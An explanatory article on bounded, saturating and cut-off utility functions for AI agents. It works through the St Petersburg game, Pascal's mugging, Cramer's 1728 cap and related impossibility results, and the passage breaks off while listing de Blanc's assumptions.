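# Bounded and cut-off utility functions for AI agents, and how each treats tiny probabilities

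## Expected utility and tiny chances of huge gains

A bounded utility function scores outcomes so that no outcome, however large, scores above some fixed finite number. Mathematicians first proposed one in the eighteenth century to solve a puzzle about gambling, and economists, philosophers and people who work on artificial agents have since taken up the idea for much the same reason. Without a limit on how much the size of an outcome can count, an agent that weighs outcomes by size and probability will sometimes give up nearly everything it has for a tiny chance of something enormous.

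### Agents, lotteries and expected utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that ranks its options and chooses the highest-ranked one. It may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard example in writing on AI safety is a program whose only goal is to make paperclips, so its outcomes differ only in x, the number of paperclips. If each option yielded a known number of paperclips, ranking the options would be easy. Usually the number is uncertain, so the program has to choose between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1.

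To rank lotteries the agent needs a utility function, a rule u(x) that assigns a number to every outcome and gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser.

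Suppose the program can run an old machine, which will certainly make 40 paperclips, or a new one, which will make 100 with probability 0.5 and none otherwise. If u(x) = x, the old machine has an expected utility of 40 and the new one has 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the program runs the new machine. If u(x) = √x, the old machine has an expected utility of about 6.3 and the new one has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the program runs the old machine. The program chooses differently in the two cases even though both functions assign higher utility to more paperclips.

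The gaps between utilities therefore matter, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet scores 0 and being dry with free hands scores 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better by 4.4 to 4. The only changes that can never alter a choice are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes can move a ceiling on utility but cannot create or remove one, so whether an agent's utility has a ceiling is a real fact about its preferences.

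In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the harmless rescaling just described. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets the conditions out:

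- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

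The four conditions don't determine the shape of the utility function. As long as every lottery has finitely many outcomes, an agent with u(x) = x meets all four, and so does an agent whose utility stops rising at a million. An argument for a ceiling therefore has to rest on something other than these conditions.

### Diminishing returns are not a ceiling

The square root made the program cautious because it is concave. A utility function is concave when each additional unit adds no more utility than the last. With the square root, each unit adds strictly less, which economists call diminishing returns or diminishing marginal utility.

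The classic statement comes from a 1738 Latin paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. The man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, although its average payout is 10,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. With this function, every fair bet lowers a person's expected utility. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance, the bet leaves each as well off as having √(50 × 150), or just under 87, ducats for certain. For a player who starts with 200, the same bet is equivalent to losing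 only about 6 ducats.

A utility function can have diminishing returns everywhere and still be unbounded. The square root of x exceeds any number N as soon as x exceeds N². The logarithm grows far more slowly. With u(x) = log₁₀(1 + x), 9 paperclips have a utility of 1, 99 have a utility of 2, and every further unit of utility takes roughly ten times as many paperclips as the last. But some number of paperclips is always enough to reach any given utility, so the logarithm is unbounded too.

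Whether a concave utility function has a ceiling depends on how fast its returns diminish. Under a natural logarithm, the nth paperclip adds roughly 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number. If each paperclip instead added half as much as the one before, the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 2.

### The St Petersburg game

The puzzle Bernoulli wanted to solve came from his cousin Nicolas. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, and 4 if it comes on the third, with the prize doubling for each further toss.

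| Heads first comes on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 512 | 1/2 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2 |

Each row adds one half to the expected prize, and there are infinitely many rows, so the expected prize is infinite. A maximiser with u(x) = x would therefore pay any finite price to play. But the player wins 2 coins or fewer three times in four, and Nicolas Bernoulli thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

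A finite version of the game also shows where the value comes from. Suppose the game stops after 40 tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. The expected prize is now 20 coins, and an agent with u(x) = x would pay up to that amount to play. Half of the expected prize comes from tosses 21 to 40, though the chance of reaching toss 21 is less than one in a million.

Bernoulli's logarithm gives the original game a finite value. By his calculation, it is worth 2 ducats to a player who owns nothing, about 3 to one who owns ten, about 4 to one who owns a hundred and about 6 to one who owns a thousand. But in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger observed that larger prizes bring the paradox back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts. With a square-root utility function, prizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so every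 row of the table again adds one half. With log₁₀(1 + x), the prizes have to grow much faster, from 9 to 99, 9,999 and 99,999,999. Suitable prizes exist for every utility function without a ceiling, because some prize always has a utility as high as the next row requires.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers such a game is lying, because no bank is indefinitely large. The encyclopedia cites a response from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson: if the agent gives any probability above zero to the bank's being able to pay, that probability times infinity is still infinite. The game also has an odd consequence that doesn't depend on the bank. Every prize is finite but the game's expected utility is infinite, so a maximiser that has just won a billion coins would give them back to play again.

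### Pascal's mugging

The same problem arises in a second case, which involves only finite numbers. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) names the case after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly loss. In Yudkowsky's case, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

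The arrows are a notation for very large finite numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger's story is absurd, and a sensible agent gives it a tiny probability. One formal version of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction, sets the prior probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the probability. Very short programs can describe these numbers. Suppose one more arrow adds ten bits to the program. Going from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑3 people then divides the probability by 1,024, but it raises the number of people at stake from about 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the known universe has atoms.

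Readers of the post objected that refusing to pay might just as easily save people as kill them, so the two possibilities cancel. This works only if they cancel exactly. If one is more probable than the other by a single part in 10¹⁰⁰, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything else in the calculation. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that actually works out the probabilities, since nothing outside its code would correct a ridiculous answer. He offered no solution that satisfied him.

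Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story with numbers small enough to work through. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet in exchange for extra happy days of life. Pascal is a maximiser whose utility is the number of happy days he will live, and the wallet is worth one such day to him. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the deal exactly fair, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, less the one day that the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

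Diminishing returns alone would not have saved him. Suppose the paperclip program is in his place, with one paperclip to lose and the same probability of 10⁻¹⁶. If its utility is √x, keeping the paperclip is worth 1 and a promise of 10¹⁸ paperclips is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁹, or one ten-millionth, so it refuses. If the mugger then promises 10³⁴ paperclips, the offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10, and the program hands over its paperclip. With a utility of log₁₀(1 + x), the paperclip is worth about 0.3, and the mugger has to promise a number of paperclips written as 1 followed by 10 quadrillion zeros to make the offer worth 1. That number is enormous, but the mugger can state it in one short sentence, and it is far smaller than 3↑↑↑3.

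These calculations keep the probability fixed as the promised prize grows, which is the weakest point in the mugger's case. Baumann (2009), in a reply to Bostrom, pointed out that the mugger reveals the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Pascal could have refused to name one until he heard the offer. If his probability fell at least a hundredfold whenever the promise grew a hundredfold, the expected gain would never rise, and he could always keep his wallet. If it fell only tenfold, the expected gain would grow tenfold with each new promise.

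The outcome then depends on whether an agent's probabilities fall that fast, and under Solomonoff induction they don't. Yudkowsky considered making them fall faster by penalising hypotheses that need a great deal of computation. This would keep the agent from handing over money for a tiny chance of a huge gain, but he disliked how it would distort the agent's beliefs about astronomy. A universe full of real galaxies needs far more computation than one where the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, so the agent would have to favour the backdrop.

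### A ceiling on utility

The other option is to bound the utility function. Suppose that each happy day adds one unit of utility up to 1,000, and that no outcome has a utility above 1,000. At Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's promise can then add at most 10⁻¹³ of a happy day to the value of the deal, which is less than a hundred-millionth of a second, however many days the mugger promises. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility because of the St Petersburg game. Gabriel Cramer had already put a ceiling on the value of money in a letter about the same game in 1728, ten years before Bernoulli's paper appeared.

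A bounded utility function may or may not reach its ceiling. According to Numericana, a mathematics reference site, the utility of money may have an asymptote, a level it approaches but never reaches, or it may be constant above a certain point. For an agent that values paperclips, one more paperclip always adds some utility, however little, if the function has an asymptote, but adds none past a certain number if the function becomes constant.

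## The two functions defined

A saturating function approaches its ceiling, c, without reaching it. A cut-off function reaches c at some finite number of paperclips, and the flat stretch beyond that number is the plateau.

Both functions are bounded, because "bounded" means that there is a limit on utility, even if there is none on the number of paperclips. The cut-off function is a special case whose utility reaches a plateau, while the other function always rises. People who take "bounded" to mean that the agent stops wanting more at some point are describing only the cut-off function.

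### The formulas

The simplest cut-off function is min(x, c), the smaller of x and c. Each paperclip adds one unit of utility until there are c of them. Among the many saturating functions, two have simple formulas:

- the hyperbolic function, cx/(x + c)
- the exponential function, c(1 − e^(−x/c)), where e is about 2.718

With the hyperbolic function, an agent with x paperclips has reached x/(x + c) of the utility ceiling. That share is 50% at c paperclips, 90% at 9c and 99% at 99c. The exponential function approaches the ceiling faster. Adding c paperclips always shrinks the gap between the agent's utility and the ceiling to about 37% of its previous size, so at 5c paperclips the gap is less than 1% of the ceiling.

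With a ceiling of 10, the three functions have these values:

| Paperclips | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.93 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.65 | 6.67 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.93 | 8.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9995 | 9.09 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 − 4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 9.90 |

The two saturating functions level off at very different rates. An agent needs 47 paperclips to reach a utility of 9.9 with the exponential function and 990 with the hyperbolic one, compared with 10 with the cut-off. A result that holds for only one of the saturating functions therefore depends on how fast that function levels off, and is little evidence about saturating functions in general.

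The cut-off has the highest value in every row after the first, and this would be true with any ceiling. A concave function that starts at zero with a slope of 1 can never exceed x, and a function with a ceiling of c can never exceed c, so min(x, c) is the highest function that meets both conditions.

A cut-off function reaches its ceiling and stays there, but it doesn't need the sharp corner of min(x, c). The function x − x²/(4c) also starts with a slope of 1, and it bends gradually until it reaches c at 2c paperclips. If it stays at c from there on, it is a cut-off function without a corner. With a ceiling of 10, its value is 7.5 at 10 paperclips and 10 at 20 or more.

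### Where the names come from

The distinction came up in an online argument about satisficers, which are agents that accept any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong had argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post dated 21 October 2011, that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would tend to become a maximiser.

One commenter objected that being satisfied ought to be part of the agent's utility function, and proposed a function that rises to 9 and stops. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The commenter thought this missed something, because they pictured a generic bounded maximiser as having a utility more like paperclips/(|paperclips| + 1). That agent would still pursue as many paperclips as it could get, and would only give less weight to low probabilities of high gains. A reply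 suggested the names "bounded maximiser" and "maximiser with cutoff", adding that a cut-off is one of many ways to bound a utility, and the commenter accepted the names.

"Bounded" and "cut-off" are not quite opposites, since a maximiser with a cut-off is also bounded. "Saturating" is a clearer name for the function that never stops rising. The vertical bars in the commenter's formula matter only if the number of paperclips can be negative, when they keep the utility above −1. For zero or more paperclips, the formula is the hyperbolic function with a ceiling of 1.

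The commenter's formula that stops at 9 sets utility equal to the *expected* number of paperclips, or to 9 if that number is at least 9. This caps an average over outcomes, whereas min(x, 9) caps the number of paperclips in each outcome before averaging. A 10% chance of 90 paperclips has an expected number of 9, so it scores 9 on the commenter's formula but only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 with min(x, 9).

### Why the ceiling and the initial slope have to match

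The commenter's two examples also have very different ceilings, and this can make a difference in ceiling look like a difference in shape. Suppose the paperclip program can have one paperclip for certain or four with probability 0.5. The options score as follows:

| Utility function | One for certain | Four with probability 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 9) | 1 | 2 | gamble |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | sure paperclip |
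| 9x/(x + 9) | 0.9 | 1.38 | gamble |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | sure paperclip |

In the top two rows, the saturating agent is more cautious than the agent with a cut-off because its ceiling is lower. Across all four rows, both kinds of agent gamble when the ceiling is 9 and decline when it is 1.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes an agent's choices, so giving the functions equal ceilings is not enough to make them comparable. For example, an agent with the function 10x/(x + 1) makes the same choices as one with x/(x + 1), although the first function has a ceiling of 10 and the second has a ceiling of 1. Rescaling does not change the ratio of the ceiling to the slope at zero. This ratio is the number of paperclips the agent would need to reach its ceiling if each one added utility at the initial rate. The slope of 10x/(x + 1) at zero is 10, so its ratio is 1,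 the same as for x/(x + 1). The cut-off, hyperbolic and exponential functions with ceiling c all have a slope of 1 at zero, so the ratio for each is c.

Because the slopes match, the three agents value the first few paperclips almost equally, so any disagreement about larger amounts must come from how each function levels off.

Another convention is to match the amounts at which the functions reach half their ceilings. With equal initial slopes, those amounts are c/2 for the cut-off, about 0.69c for the exponential function and c for the hyperbolic one. Matching them would change many of the numbers in a comparison, but neither saturating function would have a plateau.

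### Cut-offs and steps

A step function assigns a utility of 1 if there are at least c paperclips and 0 otherwise. It is easy to confuse with min(x, c), where x is the number of paperclips, because both stop rising at c. But they differ below c. If c is 10, nine paperclips are nine tenths as good as ten under min(x, c) and no better than none under the step function.

The expected utility of a lottery under a step function is simply the probability of getting at least c paperclips. An agent with a step function will therefore take long odds when it would otherwise fall short. Here are four options, again with c = 10:

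| Utility function | 9 for certain | 10 with probability 0.2 | 5 for certain | 10 with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Exponential | 5.93 | 1.26 | 3.93 | 3.16 |
| Hyperbolic | 4.74 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Step | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the agent with the step function would trade nine certain paperclips for a 20% chance of ten. The agent with the cut-off is indifferent between a certain five and a 50% chance of ten, because min(x, c) is a straight line up to c. Both saturating agents prefer the certain five. The step function is flat at zero, so no rescaling can give it an initial slope of 1, and it does not belong in a comparison that matches initial slopes.

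### Cramer's cap

The mathematician Gabriel Cramer used a cut-off function to value the St Petersburg game in a letter of 21 May 1728. Richard Pulskamp translated the letter in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli, 2013). Cramer wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. The game's expected prize is infinite only because of the huge sums a player wins if heads comes very late, such as on the hundredth or thousandth toss. Cramer thought such a sum gave no more pleasure, and no more reason to play, than 10 or 20 million coins.

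He therefore treated every sum above 2²⁴ coins, or 16,777,216, as equal to 2²⁴. He chose that number for convenience, since the prizes are powers of two. Each of the first 24 tosses contributes half a coin to the expected value, as in the uncapped game, for a total of 12. From the 25th toss on, the prize counts as 2²⁴ while the probability keeps halving, so these tosses contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 in total. The game is therefore worth 13 coins.

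Cramer also described the cap as a limit on what he could receive. A player whose utility is the number of coins would also value the game at 13 if the bank held only 2²⁴ coins. If a richer bank took over, the game would be worth more to that player but would still be worth 13 to a player whose utility is capped.

Daniel Bernoulli, who printed the letter in his own paper ten years later, thought the capped game was worth only 12. He argued that a player about to make the 25th toss is already certain to end up with at least 2²⁴ − 1 coins. That is practically 2²⁴, so nothing after the 24th toss should count. In a footnote to the English translation, Karl Menger called this remark obscure, because nobody can win 2²⁴ − 1 coins in the game.

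Cramer's figure is correct. A player who reaches the 25th toss has won nothing so far but is certain to win a prize worth the full 2²⁴. The probability of getting that far is 1 in 2²⁴, so this prospect is worth the one coin in dispute. Bernoulli's figure fits a different game, in which the player collects 1 coin for the first tail, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on until heads comes up. After 24 tails, that player holds 2²⁴ − 1 coins, and each of the 24 payments has an expected value of half a coin.

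Nicolas Bernoulli disagreed more deeply with Cramer, because he believed that people ignore the largest prizes for being so improbable. Cramer had a different doubt, and admitted in the same letter that his assumption was not quite right, because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

His example is consistent with a cap at 2²⁴. Since 10 million is below the cap and 100 million is above it, the larger sum is worth about 1.7 times the smaller. The difficulty arises when both sums are above the cap. Cramer's function gives 20 million and 100 million coins the same utility, so representing a preference for 100 million requires a function that still rises above 20 million. With the same ceiling, 100 million coins have about 1.4 times the utility of 20 million under the exponential function and about 1.6 times under the hyperbolic one.

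Cramer tried the square root rather than a function of this kind. Under the square root, 40 million coins give twice the pleasure of 10 million. The game then has an expected utility of about 1.71, the square root of about 2.9. Cramer concluded that a player should pay a little under 3 coins, which he thought closer to ordinary judgement than 13. But the square root has no ceiling, so a game with faster-growing prizes would again have infinite expected utility. A saturating function keeps Cramer's ceiling and also meets his objection to it.

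### Cramer's game with a saturating function

The table below shows how much a saturating function would have changed Cramer's answer. It lists how much individual tosses contribute to the expected utility of his game, for a player who starts with nothing and whose utility has a ceiling of 2²⁴.

| Heads first comes on toss | Prize | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
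| 20 | 524,288 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.485 |
| 23 | 4,194,304 | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.400 |
| 24 | 8,388,608 | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.333 |
| 25 | 16,777,216 | 0.500 | 0.316 | 0.250 |
| 26 | 33,554,432 | 0.250 | 0.216 | 0.167 |
| 27 | 67,108,864 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| All tosses | | 13.00 | 12.55 | 12.25 |

The contribution of toss n to the hyperbolic total is 1/2 × 1/(1 + 2ⁿ⁻²⁵), which is 1/4 for toss 25. Tosses 24 and 26 contribute 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1/2, and so does every other pair at equal distances from toss 25. There are 24 such pairs, the last being tosses 1 and 49, so the first 49 tosses add up to 24 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 12.25. All later tosses together add less than a ten-millionth.

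These totals are utilities, but they can also be read as coins, because sums of 12 or 13 coins are so small compared with the ceiling that all three functions are practically straight lines there. A utility of 12.25 corresponds to a guaranteed payment of 12.25 coins, to well within a thousandth of a coin.

Changing the shape of the function therefore changes the value of the game by at most three quarters of a coin, and nearly all of that difference comes from tosses after the 20th. Moving the ceiling has an effect of similar size. Each doubling adds half a coin under any of the three functions, so a player with a hyperbolic function would value the game at 13 coins if the ceiling were about 2.8 times as high. Cramer placed the limit only roughly, at 10 or 20 million coins. With the cut-off, the game is worth about 12.6 coins at the lower limit and about 13.1 at the higher one.

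### Small stakes

The choice of function makes even less difference when every possible prize is small compared with the ceiling, because the saturating functions are almost straight near zero. At x paperclips, the hyperbolic function falls short of x by a fraction x/(x + c), and the exponential function by about half as much. For 100 paperclips and a ceiling c of a million, the shortfalls are about 0.01% and 0.005%. Daniel Bernoulli made the same observation about his own curve. If a player's fortune is very large compared with the possible gains, the relevant stretch of the curve is almost a straight line, and the ordinary expected value is approximately right.

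This gives a simple test for when agents with the three functions will agree. If no option can yield more than s paperclips, they will all choose one option over another when its expected number of paperclips is higher by more than a fraction s/c. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since the agents often agree about closer calls too.

The program's choice between its two machines shows how the disagreement shrinks as the ceiling rises. The old machine makes 40 paperclips for certain, and the new one makes 100 with probability 0.5.

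| Ceiling | Utility function | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Cut-off | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | Exponential | 33.0 | 31.6 |
| 100 | Hyperbolic | 28.6 | 25 |
| 1,000 | Cut-off | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | Exponential | 39.2 | 47.6 |
| 1,000 | Hyperbolic | 38.5 | 45.5 |

With a ceiling of 100, the agent with the cut-off runs the new machine and both saturating agents run the old one. With a ceiling of 1,000, all three run the new machine. The new machine's expected output is 25% higher and its largest output is 100, so the test guarantees agreement for any ceiling above 400.

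The agreement also depends on where the agent starts, because the three functions have equal slopes only at zero. If an agent already has a million paperclips and the ceiling is a million, one more paperclip adds about 0.37 units of utility with the exponential function, 0.25 with the hyperbolic function and none with the cut-off.

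## What every ceiling does, whatever its shape

A ceiling limits how much any prize can add to the value of a lottery. Suppose an agent's utility is 0 with no paperclips and can never exceed c. The agent can have s paperclips for certain, or a probability p of a larger prize and nothing otherwise. The sure option has a utility of u(s). The prize has a utility of at most c, so the lottery has an expected utility of at most pc, and the agent can prefer the lottery only if

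p > u(s)/c

This holds whatever the function's shape. If p is no higher than u(s)/c, no prize is large enough to make the agent prefer the lottery. If p is higher, some finite prize is large enough, because every function with ceiling c gets arbitrarily close to c.

Three agents each have a utility ceiling of 1,000 and can either keep 10 paperclips for certain or gamble them for a larger prize. With the cut-off function, 10 paperclips have a utility of 10, so the agent won't gamble them if the probability of winning is below 1%. This threshold is 0.995% with the exponential function and 0.990% with the hyperbolic one. At a probability of 0.5%, all three agents keep their paperclips even if the prize is 3↑↑↑↑3, while an agent with u(x) = x gives them up for a prize of 2,001. At 2%, all three agents gamble if the prize is large enough. The prize must be at least 501 paperclips with the cut-off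 function, 689 with the exponential and 981 with the hyperbolic.

The threshold falls as the ceiling rises, so a very high ceiling gives little protection. With a ceiling of 10²⁰ happy days, Pascal's threshold for risking one sure day is about 10⁻²⁰. His probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is well above that, so he hands over his wallet. Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), makes this point and adds that even an agent with a low ceiling would pay the mugger something, since a tiny chance of a large gain is still worth a little. A mugger who kept coming back might eventually take everything. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum essay defending bounded utility, therefore goes too far in claiming that a bounded agent can't be exploited this way.

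### The devil's deals

An agent with a ceiling also turns down some gambles that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this follows from having a ceiling. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on.

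| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each deal seems better than the one before, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and barely raises the risk. But someone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

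Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, it ranks some finite payoff at that probability above the sure one. They call a theory timid if, for any reduction in probability, however small, it ranks some chance of a payoff at least as high as the reduced chance of any larger finite payoff. They prove that every theory must be timid, be reckless, or deny transitivity.

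The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, there is some size of step, say 0.1%, at which a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the fall in probability. Start with any sure payoff and take one such step after another. At 0.1% a step, the probability drops below one in a million after 13,809 steps, and more steps will take it below any other positive number. Each lottery is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the sure payoff, and the theory is reckless. Even if the steps shrink, they can't stall at a probability above zero, because the definition counts every number in some interval around a probability as close to it. One step can therefore reach the point where they would stall, and the next can pass it.

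A maximiser ranks lotteries by a single number, so its preferences are transitive and it must be timid or reckless. Which it is depends only on whether its utility has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, for any sure payoff and any probability p, however small, some prize has more than 1/p times the payoff's utility. The agent prefers a probability p of that prize to the sure payoff, so it is reckless. With a ceiling, some payoff has at least 99.9% of the highest possible utility. Cutting its probability by 0.1% then loses at least as much expected utility as any increase in its size can add, and the same reasoning works for smaller cuts. The agent is therefore timid and turns down one of the devil's deals. Which deal it turns down depends on its utility function.

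Other kinds of caution don't remove the need for a ceiling. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a lottery. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such an agent still multiplies the utility of a long shot's prize by some positive weight, so if the utility has no ceiling, the agent will choose the long shot when the prize is large enough.

A ceiling also doesn't limit losses. Yudkowsky's mugger threatened to kill people, and an agent whose utility has a ceiling but no floor will pay to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible enough outcome. A floor solves that problem the way a ceiling does for gains, but Beckstead and Thomas find it harder to defend. An agent near its floor will accept a much longer period of suffering for a slightly better chance of escaping it, even though a year of misery seems no less bad for coming after many others.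 The paperclip program avoids the issue because it can't have fewer than zero paperclips.

### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The trilemma means a maximiser has to accept one drawback or the other. Separate arguments support the ceiling by showing that unbounded utility conflicts with basic principles of choice once a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes.

The simplest argument uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. For an agent with u(x) = x, let A be the St Petersburg game, B five paperclips for certain and C nothing. B ranks between A and C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing the game has infinite expected utility, so every mixture with any chance of A is better than B. Kosonen uses a similar argument to show that the standard conditions imply bounded utility when they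 apply to infinite lotteries.

Someone who defends unbounded utility could give up continuity, but Kosonen describes a further problem. An agent holds a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game. Once it learns its prize, it can pay $100 to exchange the prize for a new ticket to the ordinary game. Any prize is finite, so it will always want to make the exchange. It can foresee this, and it would rather pay $50 now to rule the exchange out. It then holds its original ticket but has lost $50, which it could have kept by refusing every offer.

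Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, shows that the conflict doesn't depend on expected utility at all. The first result concerns an agent with preferences over every possible lottery, including those with infinitely many outcomes. It shows that these preferences can't have all three of the following properties:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
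- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that an even chance of the next outcome or a fixed baseline is better than the current outcome for certain.
- Dominance: if every part of a lottery is replaced with something better, the lottery as a whole becomes better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

The proof doesn't require the agent to have a utility function, to have transitive preferences, or to be able to compare every pair of lotteries. An example with paperclips and u(x) = x shows how the proof works.

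| Prize | Probability | Exchange for an even chance of nothing or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 27 |
| and so on | | |

Each exchange is an improvement. For instance, a sure paperclip becomes an even chance of three, which is worth 1.5. By dominance, making all the exchanges at once must improve the lottery. But the probability of winning three paperclips is still 1/8 (now half of 1/4), and the probabilities of each larger prize and of nothing, which is 1/2, are also unchanged. The agent therefore has to prefer the lottery to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

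With a ceiling, the proof fails at the second property. If one paperclip has a utility of about 1 and the ceiling is 1,000, the utility can double only nine times, because a tenth doubling would exceed the ceiling.

Christiano's second result weakens dominance but assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It requires only that a lottery is better than an outcome if each of its parts is better than that outcome, and worse if each part is worse. Suppose a lottery yields a utility of 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16 and so on. Pairing 1 with −3, 9 with −27 and so on makes every part worse than a sure 0. Leaving 1 alone and pairing −3 with 9, −27 with 81 and so on makes every part better. The agent must therefore rank the lottery both above and below a sure 0.

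Christiano considers a ceiling the easiest solution but doubts that people are free to choose it, because a utility function describes what someone wants. A commenter on the post quotes an older remark, "The utility function is not up for grabs." This is a good objection for a person who values life without limit, but a weaker one for the designer of an artificial agent, who has to choose some utility function and can reasonably prefer one that gives consistent choices.

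Several other commenters rejected the infinite lotteries instead. They held that unbounded utility is harmless as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough, and that no agent needs preferences over lotteries where those outcomes are more probable. Christiano doubted that anyone can avoid such lotteries by treating each decision as having finitely many outcomes. He argued that a child may go on to face any of infinitely many decisions, so parents deciding how to raise the child already face infinitely many outcomes.

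### An agent that considers every computable world

For one kind of agent, extreme outcomes are never improbable enough. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considered an agent that acts, receives a perception, acts again and continues forever. The main theorem makes four assumptions:

- Every computable environment has a probability above zero. A computable environment is one in which a program could work out each perception from the agent's actions so far.
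- A program can calculate, from the description of any computable environment, a positive number that the environment's probability is sure to equal or exceed. Solomonoff-style priors, which favour short programs, meet this condition.
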